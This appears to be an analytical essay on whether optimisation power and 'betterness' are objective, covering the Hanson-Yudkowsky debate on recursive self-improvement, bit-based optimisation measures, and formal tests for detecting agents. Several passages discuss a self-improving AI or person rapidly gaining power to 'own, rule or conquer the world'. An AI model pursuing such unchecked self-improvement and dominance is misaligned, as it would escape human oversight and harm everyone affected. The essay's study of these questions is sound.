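# Whether optimisation power and betterness are features of the world, and what follows for self-improving AI

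## The question and the dispute it came from

Optimisation power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process steers events towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering from worse to better. The process may be a person, a computer program or natural selection. The economist Robin Hanson used the word "betterness" in 2011 to mock a theory about artificial intelligence. It names the relation "is better than" and, in his use, also a supposed general quality of being better at or for everything. Both notions raise the question of how much of what they describe is objective structure, and how much exists only because somebody has supplied a standard. Objective structure here means a pattern that different observers could discover and use for prediction, whatever they prefer. The answer matters for forecasts about AI because some researchers expect machines to improve their own intelligence,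 and an improvement has to be an improvement by some measure.

A home baker likes bread with an open crumb and a dark crust, and she can say which of any two loaves she prefers. Her ranking of outcomes from worse to better is a preference ordering. If she mixed random amounts of flour, water, yeast and salt and guessed at the oven time, the result would mostly be inedible. The probabilities of the possible results form a reference distribution, which gives the chances that outcomes would have without the process being measured, in this case her skill. Her optimisation power is the improbability, under that distribution, of a loaf that she would rank at least as high as the one she makes. If random mixing would do as well only once in a thousand tries, her optimisation power is fairly high. Her neighbour, who likes dense flat bread, would rank the same loaf low and so credit her with very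 little optimisation.

Suppose the baker now changes the way she experiments. She buys a scale, keeps a notebook and alters one ingredient at a time. Unlike better bread, a better method helps her find further improvements to both the bread and the method. Recursive self-improvement is the same process in software, where an AI system improves itself or its successors and the improved systems make further improvements. After the scale and the notebook, the baker has little left to gain. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and his main opponent is about whether a machine's gains would also soon run out.

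### The debate of 2008

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that people would need to invent only one machine more intelligent than themselves, since that machine could design its own successors. In late 2008, Robin Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated a strong version of this idea on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" was their word for a generally intelligent AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

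Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement, keep the main gains to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers were unusually good tools for making better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its inventions do not seem to have made it radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few key ones, and that the small ones usually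 accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and added some of his own. One was recursivity, by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its further work or changes its own structure. He thought recursivity, together with the advantage earlier wins give in later rounds, explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

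Yudkowsky's side of the argument relied on a view of intelligence that he described in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from the same autumn. He wrote that if he believes someone is a powerful intelligence and knows something about their preferences, he expects events to move up that person's preference ordering. He can expect this without knowing how it will happen, just as a weak chess player can expect a grandmaster to win without foreseeing a single move. Quantifying this power requires the preference ordering and a measure over the possible outcomes, which can be a simple count if there are finitely many. The size of the target is the share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one, and writers usually convert it into bits, a logarithmic unit. Yudkowsky expects an AI to gain such power quickly because of the recursivity in his list. Designing AI also requires hitting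 small targets, so an AI that became good at it could work on the machinery that does the designing.

A later post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which represents what we would expect if we did nothing or took some standard action. It also states the hope that optimisation can be measured on one scale across very different contexts, as information can be in bits. In both versions, though, someone has to supply the ordering before optimisation can be measured.

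### Hanson's parody

Hanson returned to the subject in "The Betterness Explosion", a short post of 21 June 2011 that now appears with his other writings on the topic in *Our Future*. He had made the same kind of argument about cities a year earlier. By his rough estimate, land and buildings around New York made up over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002, and nobody understands at a deep level why the city works so well. He imagined a genius who discovers a mathematical theory of cities, builds the perfect one, earns trillions and spends the money on a war machine. Nobody fears this, he argued, because good cities come mostly from getting a lot of details right.

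The 2011 post starts from a more general complaint. Everybody wants things to be better, but billions of people struggle year after year to make a few things slightly better, perhaps because they lack the right grand unified theory of betterness. Suppose someone discovers the basics of one and applies it to his own health, wealth, organisation and work ethic, and also to the theory itself. After several rounds he has a much better theory, which he can use to start a better business, choose better investments, run for office or raise a better army. He may soon own, rule or conquer the world, so it would be very important that the first person to find the theory be nice.

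Hanson's story is modelled on the intelligence explosion, and its line about niceness imitates the concern of Yudkowsky and others that the first powerful AI should have benevolent goals. Hanson then says the story sounds silly, and gives two reasons. The first is that people have little reason to expect a useful unified theory of betterness beyond what they already know. The second is that betterness "seems mostly a concept about us and what we want", so he asks why it should correspond to anything in the world about which someone could make powerful discoveries.

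He then replaces "betterness" with "intelligence". He wants the reader to reject, or at least demand much better evidence for, the story in which one person with a powerful theory of intelligence builds one machine that is good at making itself more intelligent, and within days or weeks that machine can do almost anything. He does not deny that future creatures may be far more mentally capable than people are, or that the growth of capability may speed up, as growth has before.

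Hanson disputes the premise that intelligence is a single thing that a theory could capture. He argues that when people call a person, a company or a nation intelligent, they mean that it has many useful mental capabilities suited to its tasks and goals, not that it has a further capability called intelligence. Making something broadly smarter requires improving a wide range of those capabilities, and in general there is no fast way to do that. He allows an exception for lifting artificial restrictions. If a person has been drugged until he can hardly think, removing the drug will raise most of his abilities at once. Otherwise, Hanson thinks it is very hard to improve many different capacities together, because theories that are both very general and very useful are rare. He does not claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

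The post contains two objections to the intelligence explosion story, and the second is more serious. The first is that betterness depends on what people want. By itself, this does little to weaken the story. People invented the rules of chess, and winning matters only because players care about it, yet programmers have made powerful discoveries about how to win. Even when people set the goal, there can be much to discover about how to reach it. Much of mental ability also consists of predicting what comes next from past evidence, which is hardly a peculiarly human taste. The second objection is that intelligence is a bundle of many capacities, with no single way to improve them all. If true, this would seriously weaken the story, even if every one of those capacities were objective.

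Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) responds to a related complaint, that arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on Platonism, here the idea that intelligence is a pure essence existing apart from particular minds. Alexander replies that they need intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. He uses examples from humans and animals to argue that claims about intelligence in this loose sense are often true, and adds that thinking in such terms has been the most fruitful approach to AI so far. He concludes that this is enough to make an intelligence explosion a coherent idea. That seems right, but it doesn't show that an explosion is likely, or provide the signs of a powerful general theory that Hanson had asked for.

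Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky include in their book, gives each man's probability for the sudden rise of a single hand-coded AI, meaning one written as software rather than copied from a human brain. Hanson's is under 1% and Yudkowsky's is over 10%, though Yudkowsky could hold that view and still think the event improbable. Interest in the broader idea has since grown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade, and that people should prepare now because they cannot always leave the resulting problems to later AI systems.

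### Five claims

A pair of odds cannot show where two people part ways, because a sudden rise requires several things to be true together. At least five claims are in play:

1. Given an ordering and a baseline, the degree of optimisation is a fact.
2. An observer can read the ordering off the world, without having to supply it.
3. Some things are better whatever anyone prefers, or at least better for almost every preference.
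4. One capacity raises performance on most tasks.
5. A few general changes can improve that capacity, and an AI could find such changes for itself, with sustained returns.

They run roughly from modest to ambitious, and none of them entails the one below it.

Once the baker's ranking and the random-mixing baseline are fixed, anyone can calculate how rare a loaf as good as hers would be, and a neighbour who dislikes the loaf will get the same answer. But the calculation works equally well for any other ranking, including one that someone writes after opening the oven to put whatever is inside at the top, even a burnt loaf. So having a correct figure for each ranking doesn't establish whether the baking has a ranking of its own. To find one, an observer would need other evidence, such as which loaves the baker throws away and what she does when the oven runs hot.

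If the evidence is good, a stranger at the kitchen window can tell that the baker wants a dark crust, but not whether dark crusts are good. A burglar's goal may be just as easy to identify. Getting from goals to value takes a further argument, and here the list combines two ideas of very unequal strength. The first, that some things are better even if nobody prefers them, is a thesis in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what judgements of value are about. The second, that some things help with almost any aim, is a much more ordinary observation about means. Someone who denies that there are any moral facts can still agree that money and spare time serve most purposes.

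Money also shows that something can be useful for nearly every preference without being general intelligence. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader (apparently Hanson, since Yudkowsky's answer begins "Robin") points out that wealth and power, too, let people reach goals that were unlikely beforehand. A rich man can get an excellent loaf of bread without knowing how to cook. Yudkowsky answers that by intelligence he means optimisation that works across domains and gets a lot from limited resources, not just a quantity of optimisation in some arbitrary domain.

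Whether any single capacity fits that description is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on which tasks one counts. Hanson (2014) defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. Any such average needs a task distribution, which is a set of tasks and a weight for each. Psychologists speak of a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tasks. Such a factor suggests that one capacity may underlie all the scores, but the correlation could have other causes.

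A capacity that helps with most tasks might still be slow and tedious to improve. Physical fitness, for example, helps with most sports, but it consists of many gradual changes in heart, lungs and muscle, and each extra month of training tends to add less than the month before. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, and guesses that a system needs thousands of good modules to perform well across a wide range of tasks. Those who expect an intelligence explosion put more weight on architectural insights, which are changes to a thinking system's general design that improve it on many tasks at once, rather than adding knowledge or skill in one. Even if such insights exist, an AI might be unable to find them unaided, or might find the first few and then stall. That depends on the returns to research, meaning how much capability a given increase in research effort adds, and whether that amount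 rises or falls as capability grows.

A person can also accept a later claim without accepting an earlier one. Someone may hold that things are better only by the standards of some person or creature, and still expect a machine to improve itself very fast, because the machine needs only some standard to improve against and its designers can supply one. Someone who firmly believes in objective value may, for Hanson's reasons, expect no intelligence explosion.

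The five claims together also don't imply a lone conqueror like the one in Hanson's parody. In the 2014 essay, he asks why one small project should innovate faster than everyone else combined, when the rest of the world is also trying as hard as it can. If better software speeds up software development nearly as much outside the project as inside it, the project gains little advantage over the rest of the world.

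## Measuring optimisation in bits

The first of the five claims is that the degree of optimisation is a fact once someone has fixed an ordering and a baseline. A small example is enough to test this, because the measure takes only a few steps. Yudkowsky described it in *Optimization* (2008) and then more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power*. For a finite list of outcomes, he takes the share that rank at least as high as the actual one and converts it into bits by taking the base-2 logarithm and reversing the sign:

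OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes x′ with x′ ⪰ x / number of all outcomes)

Here OP stands for optimisation power, x is the outcome achieved, and x′ ⪰ x means that x′ ranks at least as high as x. Each additional bit halves the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as x, so at 20 bits the share is about one in a million. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle, let alone one as good as a Corolla, so the car gets an enormous score even though better cars are possible.

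### One outcome and five scores

A machine might have 1,024 possible states, all equally likely when nobody touches it. An engineer works on it, and it ends up in the state she ranks fourth. Four of the 1,024 states, or 1/256, are at least as good by her ranking, so the score is 8 bits. In the table below, the machine and its final state stay the same, and only the observer's inputs to the calculation change.

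| Change to the inputs | Share ranked at least as high | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/1,024 | 8 bits |
| Reverse the ordering | 1,021/1,024 | about 0.004 bits |
| Use an ordering that puts this outcome first | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| Give the top four states half the baseline probability | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Split each of the top four into 16 states and weight all states equally | 64/1,084 | about 4.1 bits |

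The reversed ordering belongs to someone who wants the opposite of what the engineer wants. By his ranking, almost any other state would have been better. Like the baker's neighbour, he can accept both numbers and still think the job went badly. Left alone, the machine would score about 1.4 bits on average by either ranking, because a random state is usually better than some of the others. The score of 0.004 bits is far below that average, so zero on this scale doesn't mean an absence of optimisation.

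With 1,024 equally likely states, the highest possible score is 10 bits, and any outcome can get it if someone writes the ordering afterwards and ranks that outcome first. Yudkowsky raises the same problem with 30 coin flips. An observer could suppose that a mind wanted exactly the random-looking string that came up, which would make the result worth 30 bits. He answers that positing a goal has to shorten the description of what happens, and here the description of the goal would be as long as the string. This is a test for choosing between orderings, and it isn't part of calculating the score.

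Even with a sensible ordering, a high score isn't necessarily evidence of an optimiser. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that the score uses the probability of doing this well or better, whereas evidence depends on how likely the actual result is with an optimiser and without one. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

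The 1-bit score comes from changing the baseline. Suppose a fault makes the machine settle into one of the engineer's four favourite states half the time. Then a result this good had an even chance of happening without her, so she gets credit for only 1 bit. People often change the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that when they call AI stupid, they are measuring from the solutions that seem obvious to a human, though a snail or a chimpanzee would find them very hard. The program's performance might be impressive if measured from random noise.

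The last row needs more care. Suppose the machine has a dial with 16 positions that doesn't affect anything the engineer wants, and that moves only when the machine is in one of her top four states. A list that includes the dial positions would replace those four entries with 64, for a total of 1,084. Counting entries now gives 4.1 bits. If the list instead splits each of the 1,020 worse states into 16 and leaves the top four whole, the score rises to about 12 bits. So an observer who simply counts entries can raise or lower the score by describing some states in more detail than others.

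A simple remedy is to use probabilities and divide each old entry's probability among the new entries that replace it. If each dial position has a sixteenth of the probability of the state it came from, the top group still has 4/1,024 of the total and the score is still 8 bits. The division into states therefore matters only when it also serves as the reference distribution. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, a later post with a similar measure, defines the work done by an optimiser only once someone has specified the possible configurations, the events to distinguish among them, a probability measure and the objectives.

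### From outcomes to actions

With a reference distribution p in place of the count, as in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the formula becomes:

OP(x) = −log₂ (total of p(x′) over all x′ with x′ ⪰ x)

A score of 2 bits now means that the default chance of doing this well was one in four. The post also gives a score to an action, which may lead to several outcomes. If pₐ(x) is the probability that action a leads to x, then

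OP(a) = sum over all x of pₐ(x) × OP(x)

This is the average score of the outcomes the action might produce. The formula requires more information than an ordering can provide. Suppose the engineer must choose between an action that certainly gives her second-ranked state, worth 9 bits, and a gamble with equal chances of her first and her fourth, worth 10 and 8. The gamble also averages 9 bits, so the formula gives the two actions the same score. But if the first state is a cure for her illness and the other three are minor comforts, she should gamble, and if the fourth state is much worse than the other three, she shouldn't.

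Her ranking orders the states but doesn't specify how much better one is than the next. Those distances come from the logarithm, applied to the baseline probabilities. If her first-ranked state had been half as likely by default, with the difference spread over states below the fourth, the gamble would have come out ahead, though her preferences would be the same. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes this objection in general form. An ordering by itself can't compare gambles, and once a measure gives the states numerical values, the problem becomes ordinary maximisation of value. The same post notes that an ordering of states doesn't specify when to assess them. One process might reach the top state early and slide back, while another climbs slowly and stays there. To compare the two, someone has to decide which moment counts, or how to combine different moments.

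*Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page that defines optimisation in terms of orderings, observes that an ordering alone is enough to tell whether a process is moving up it. Comparing how strongly two processes optimise typically also requires a probability measure or a utility function.

### Using utilities instead of ranks

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the gaps between the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains why one might want this. Getting the second best of three outcomes seems a bigger achievement when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst, but its rank is the same in both cases.

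Utilities have no natural zero or unit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function u. But αu + β, with α any positive number and β any number, describes the same choices. Temperature scales are similarly arbitrary, since 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same room. A measure of optimisation shouldn't change when someone switches scale. Alex Altair ran into this problem when he tried to define optimisation using the rate at which utility changes.

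The post's way round it is to measure every utility from the worst outcome, whose utility is u_min, and ask how much of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

OP(x) = −log₂ (total of p(x′)(u(x′) − u_min) over x′ ⪰ x / the same total over all x′)

Changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect this fraction. In the example, if the engineer's best state has a utility of 1,023, the next 1,022, and so on down to 0, her fourth-ranked state scores about 7.0 bits. Adding a state with a utility of minus one million that has no chance of occurring raises the score to 8.0 bits. As the utility of that impossible state falls further, the score approaches the rank-based figure. The post's own objection, that an imaginary disaster of this kind can make the score as low as one likes, is therefore mistaken, but it is still a bad sign that an impossible event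 has any effect.

Worse, the formula can give no credit for a success. Suppose the engineer's top four states are all worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. All of the default expected utility then comes from those four, so the fraction is 1 and her success scores 0 bits. The formula also doesn't help with the case that motivated it. The worst of three outcomes contributes nothing to either total, so the second best always scores 0 bits, however good it is.

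A cleverer formula would probably not do much better either. Suppose an action's score must be the average of its outcomes' scores and must rise whenever expected utility rises. The outcome scores must then rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's result they are the same utilities with a different zero and unit. A measure that differs from utility in any other way must violate one of the two conditions. The rank-based measure does not meet the second, which is why it could give the engineer's two actions the same score when one was plainly better for her.

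### Optimisation as shortening a description

John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, gets bits from utilities by another route. An efficient code uses short labels for common things and long ones for rare things, and an outcome with probability q needs about −log₂ q bits. Wentworth builds a code from what somebody wants. He treats desirable states as if they were probable, so that they get short labels. In base 2, with Z as the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, this gives:

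P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

length of the label for x = −log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Since log₂ Z is the same for every state, each extra unit of utility shortens a state's label by one bit. Raising expected utility is therefore the same task as reducing the expected label length. That length is the sum of the entropy of the world's actual distribution, which measures its unpredictability, and the divergence of that distribution from P. If the entropy can't change, the only way to reduce the expected length is to bring the distribution closer to P.

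Say the engineer's top four states have a utility of 8 and all the others have 0. The labels for the top four are then about 3 bits long, and the rest are about 11. Moving the machine from an ordinary state to one of the top four saves 8 bits, which happens to match the original score. But utilities of 16 and 0 would describe the same preferences, and the saving would then be 16 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the general criticism that the bits saved equal the units of utility gained, so multiplying the utilities multiplies the measured optimisation. The equivalence is mathematically sound and may help with proofs about agents, but it doesn't provide a scale for comparing them.

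A commenter who posts as localdeity criticises the underlying idea that optimisation is compression. The example is a world that takes 100 bits to describe and a person who hates a randomly chosen quarter of its states and likes the rest equally. Specifying one of the states he likes still takes 99.58 bits, so guaranteeing him a good world narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, although it may matter enormously to him. Wentworth's equation still holds, because the utilities can be scaled freely, but the number of bits by which the possibilities shrink is a poor measure of how much anyone has gained.

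Yudkowsky's measure would also give 0.42 bits here. His *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a more extreme example, in which a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it to the right position counts as one bit. The second law of thermodynamics requires a bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, so entropy falls only among the things somebody cares about, and not in the universe as a whole. If people cared as much about every photon as about the switch, Yudkowsky argues, the second law would prevent them from ever optimising anything. The ordering determines which of these physical things matter and which may absorb the disorder.

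### Time, computation and solved games

None of these formulas contains a term for effort. One reader of *Optimization* complained that exhaustive search is usually the best method on a measure like this. A program that tries all 1,024 states and keeps the best scores 10 bits. A program that looks at 30 well-chosen states and finds the fourth best overall scores only 8, though most people would call it more intelligent.

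Yudkowsky already replies to this in the post. Since he counts only efficient optimisation as intelligence, he would divide the power by the resources used. The exhaustive program gets about 0.01 bits for each state it examines, and the selective one about 0.27. He calls evolution stupid by the same standard, because it needed millions of species and vast amounts of time and material for what it achieved, and human engineers are catching up fast with far less. But the division requires deciding which resources to count and how to weigh memory against time or energy.

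A participant in the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives a different reply, saying that the measure already accounts for resources such as processor cycles and memory, because a machine that spends too long calculating will have changed little in the world by the time it is measured. This works if the description includes the deadline and the hardware. For example, an exhaustive search with time to examine only 100 of the 1,024 states would find the best one less than one time in ten. But an algorithm considered on its own has no single score, because the same search would score differently after ten minutes than after ten years. The critic in that exchange preferred a test by the AI researcher Shane Legg, which averages performance over many tasks.

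"Power" is a slightly misleading name, because power in physics is a rate, whereas these scores add up. If the engineer gets the fourth-ranked state on each of two independent machines, the chance of doing at least as well on both is 1/256 × 1/256, so the two results together are worth 16 bits. A system that runs for longer can therefore collect more bits without getting any better at its task.

The score also doesn't measure how hard the target was to find. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two landscapes of the same size, one with a single smooth hill and the other with many hills. Walking uphill leads to the highest point in the first but often gets stuck on a lower hill in the second, even though a random pick is equally unlikely to land on the summit in either. Yudkowsky replies that the commenter is asking about effort, which depends on who is searching, since a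 problem that one mind solves with a short program may be impossible for another.

Yudkowsky then took the thought to an absurd conclusion. By 2008 a program could play provably correct checkers from the normal starting position. If anything a simple procedure can do needs no optimisation, then checkers needs none, since the program solves it as mechanically as water runs downhill. Some readers thought he accepted this conclusion, and one objected that a problem with a known solution can still be an optimisation problem. Yudkowsky clarified that he did count the program as an optimiser, and as the most powerful one possible for checkers, though perhaps not the most efficient. He didn't think it mattered that the program was deterministic.

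This seems right, and the opposite conclusion was tempting because the score depends on the baseline. Perfect play scores very high against a baseline of random legal moves, which would almost never produce it, but close to zero against a baseline of what one expects from a machine already running the program. Yudkowsky similarly says that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their optimising once, when they wrote the software, while the machine has to optimise in every game.

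### Whose surprise?

If knowing the program can make the bits disappear, perhaps they only measured somebody's ignorance. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* argues that a good enough predictor would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded. If optimisation means pushing the world into states that seem unlikely, and likelihood is in the observer's mind, then optimisation may be too. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything.

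The reply in that discussion uses a robot that tidies rooms. Its owner puts the chance that the room would be tidy without it at 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. The score depends on what the owner believes would have happened without the robot, even if he knew that the robot would succeed. If he became more certain that the room would have stayed untidy, the score would go up. Someone who distrusts claims about what would have happened can set up the same untidy room many times, with and without the robot, and record the results.

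I think this answers the claim that there would be no optimisation if we knew everything. Even if we knew everything about the room with the robot in it, there could still be a definite probability for the room without it.

 

Measuring optimisation in bits leaves open which comparison to run. The robot's absence could mean an empty room, a switched-off robot or a person with a broom, and each would give a different baseline. Another participant gives the example of a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argues that finding the right default distribution is most of the problem. But once someone has chosen the comparison, they can find the frequencies by observation.

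### Relative to a frame

The engineer's 8 bits and her opponent's 0.004 are both facts, in the same way that relative speeds are. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Neither speed is more real than the other, and preferring to measure from the carriage can't change the passenger's speed relative to the track to 90. This is enough to establish the first claim.

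How much we must specify depends on the quantity. The score of an outcome requires an ordering and a reference distribution. The average score of an action also requires the probabilities of its results. The saving in description length requires a unit of utility, but the engineer would make the same choices with any unit, so nothing about her could show that one is correct. Even a well-defined quantity may be impossible to calculate in practice. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody will be able to calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

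If the train speeds up, everyone walking through it gains the same speed relative to the track, so the gaps between their speeds stay the same. Likewise, adding another 1,024 equally likely states to the machine, all worse than the existing ones, raises the engineer's score from 8 bits to 9 and her favourite state's score from 10 to 11, so the favourite is still 2 bits ahead. Two observers who disagree about how many very bad states to include can therefore agree on how far apart two good outcomes are.

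The comparison between orderings and frames of reference fails in two ways. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a velocity from one frame to the other, but no rule converts a score under the engineer's ordering into a score under an unrelated one, so the states have to be ranked again. And while a physicist does not need to discover which frame belongs to the train, anyone who calls the machine an optimiser in its own right needs to discover which ordering belongs to it. All five scores in the table would be the same whether or not the machine had an ordering of its own.

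## Whether a goal can be read off a physical process

An observer could test whether the engineer's machine has an ordering of its own by disturbing it and watching where it goes. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses this idea to define an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed on the way. Unlike the bit measure, which depends on how improbable the final state was, this definition depends on whether the system recovers. It also doesn't need a preference ordering from the observer, since the experiment reveals the target states.

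One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at the same answer, whereas most software would crash or print something wrong. Similarly, if someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one ball a few inches changes where they all stop. Nor does a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

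### Bowls, thermostats and trees

A ball in a bowl meets the definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside, and does so again after a push. Flint accepts this result for a ball in a valley but calls the optimisation weak, because a barrier on the slope would stop the ball. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift the ball over the barrier, so the valley with the robot in it is a stronger optimising system.

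A room with a heater and a thermostat set to 20 degrees also qualifies. It warms up to 20 degrees from 5 or from 15, and recovers after someone opens a window. But an unheated room likewise settles at the outdoor temperature and returns to it after someone briefly lights a stove. The thermostat's dial is a clearer difference between the rooms. It makes the heated room what Flint calls retargetable, meaning that a tiny change gives the system a new target and leaves it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can retarget a robot, but moving the ball's resting place requires reshaping the bowl.

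Flint puts trees in between, since growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all of a tree's cells. A tree is very robust, in that it grows towards its full size after losing branches and can sprout a new trunk when someone cuts it down. Yet it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The DNA can do nothing without the cells, and the cells need the water and energy that the whole tree collects. So an observer may be able to identify a target without knowing which part of the system has it as a goal.

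The definition therefore separates optimisation from ordinary settling only by degree. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* points out that mathematicians already call such a target set an attractor, a connection Flint also draws. The reviewer thinks the important thing missing from the definition is learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without a learning requirement, runaway global warming counts as an optimiser of temperature.

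The requirement that the target set be small excludes cases such as a bottle cap keeping water molecules inside a bottle. The molecules were already there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. But smallness depends on what the observer counts. By the time the ball comes to rest, its energy has become heat in the bowl and the air, and the atoms can share that heat in an enormous number of ways. If we count arrangements of all the atoms, there are more with the ball at rest than with it high on the side. The target set is small only if we count positions of the ball and ignore the heat.

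### Goals as cheap predictions

We can predict a thing's behaviour from physics and what it is made of, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the physical stance, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. He thinks attributing a goal to something is justified when it predicts behaviour with less work than a physical calculation would take.

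*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Daniel Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire alone doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room near the setting". The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the neural network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but its goal is easy to describe as winning at Go. So a goal can be the best explanation even for a system that only reacts.

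Yudkowsky similarly requires that positing a goal shorten the description of what happens, and that no description without goals be better. A coin that always lands heads fails this test because we can describe its behaviour better without a goal. Goals become useful when we can disturb a system enough that we can't predict what it will do next, but can still predict where it will end up. He accepts that this depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people as machinery without needing to mention their goals.

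The best description of a process depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power but not on the observer's preferences, so goals count as objective structure in the sense used here. For example, two people with the same knowledge and computing power, one who loves Go and one who hates it, would both predict AlphaGo most easily by assuming that it is trying to win.

### Three formal tests

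Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They start with a record of a system's inputs and outputs, so the observer must already know where the system ends and its surroundings begin. The observer then supplies two lists. One contains devices, which are rules that turn inputs directly into outputs. The other contains agents, each with a goal and some rate of random departures from the best action. Averaging the probability of the record over each list, with a weight for each entry, gives M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If the observer initially considers the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

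P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the square in front and the last move, while each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the record was over 200 million times more probable under the devices than under the agents. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the record was about 900 times more probable under the agents. A trip to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still pointed strongly to an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach.

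The answers depend heavily on the lists. On one run, the triangle changed direction partway from one balloon towards another. The calculation favoured an agent if agents could switch goals, and a device if they couldn't. A triangle that followed walls was classified as a device, but "follow the walls" wasn't among the four goals. The method has no third category, so it gave a randomly moving triangle a 92% probability of being a device, even though neither list predicted its movement well.

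A longer list of devices wouldn't necessarily help. If the list contained every computable rule, with more weight on shorter programs, one of those programs could simulate agents, so describing any agent as a device would take at most a fixed number of extra bits. This makes Yudkowsky's point about the powerful mind more exact. Orseau and colleagues can restore a larger difference between the two kinds of description by penalising devices for computing time, but then everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals as well.

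Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a record of behaviour doesn't show whether a result came about on purpose or by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently.

Their data therefore come from experiments. In one example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The experimenter changes these probabilities and lets the mouse learn the new ones. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse heads left. It also adapts if the ice now usually carries it the wrong way. To find out whether the mouse cares about its position or only about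 the cheese, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means. An algorithm uses such results to draw a diagram of the decisions and their goals.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions. The most important is that agents choose the best available policy for their goals in every situation, including all the altered ones. Another is that the experimenter can replace the rule governing any variable with any other rule. Someone also has to choose the variables and distinguish those that describe events from those that describe rules.

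By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the process that trains an AI system as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. A language model with fixed weights can often change its plan when a user tells it that a command now works differently, so that exclusion doesn't fit every newer system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency", which concerns how a system responds, not whether it has experiences.

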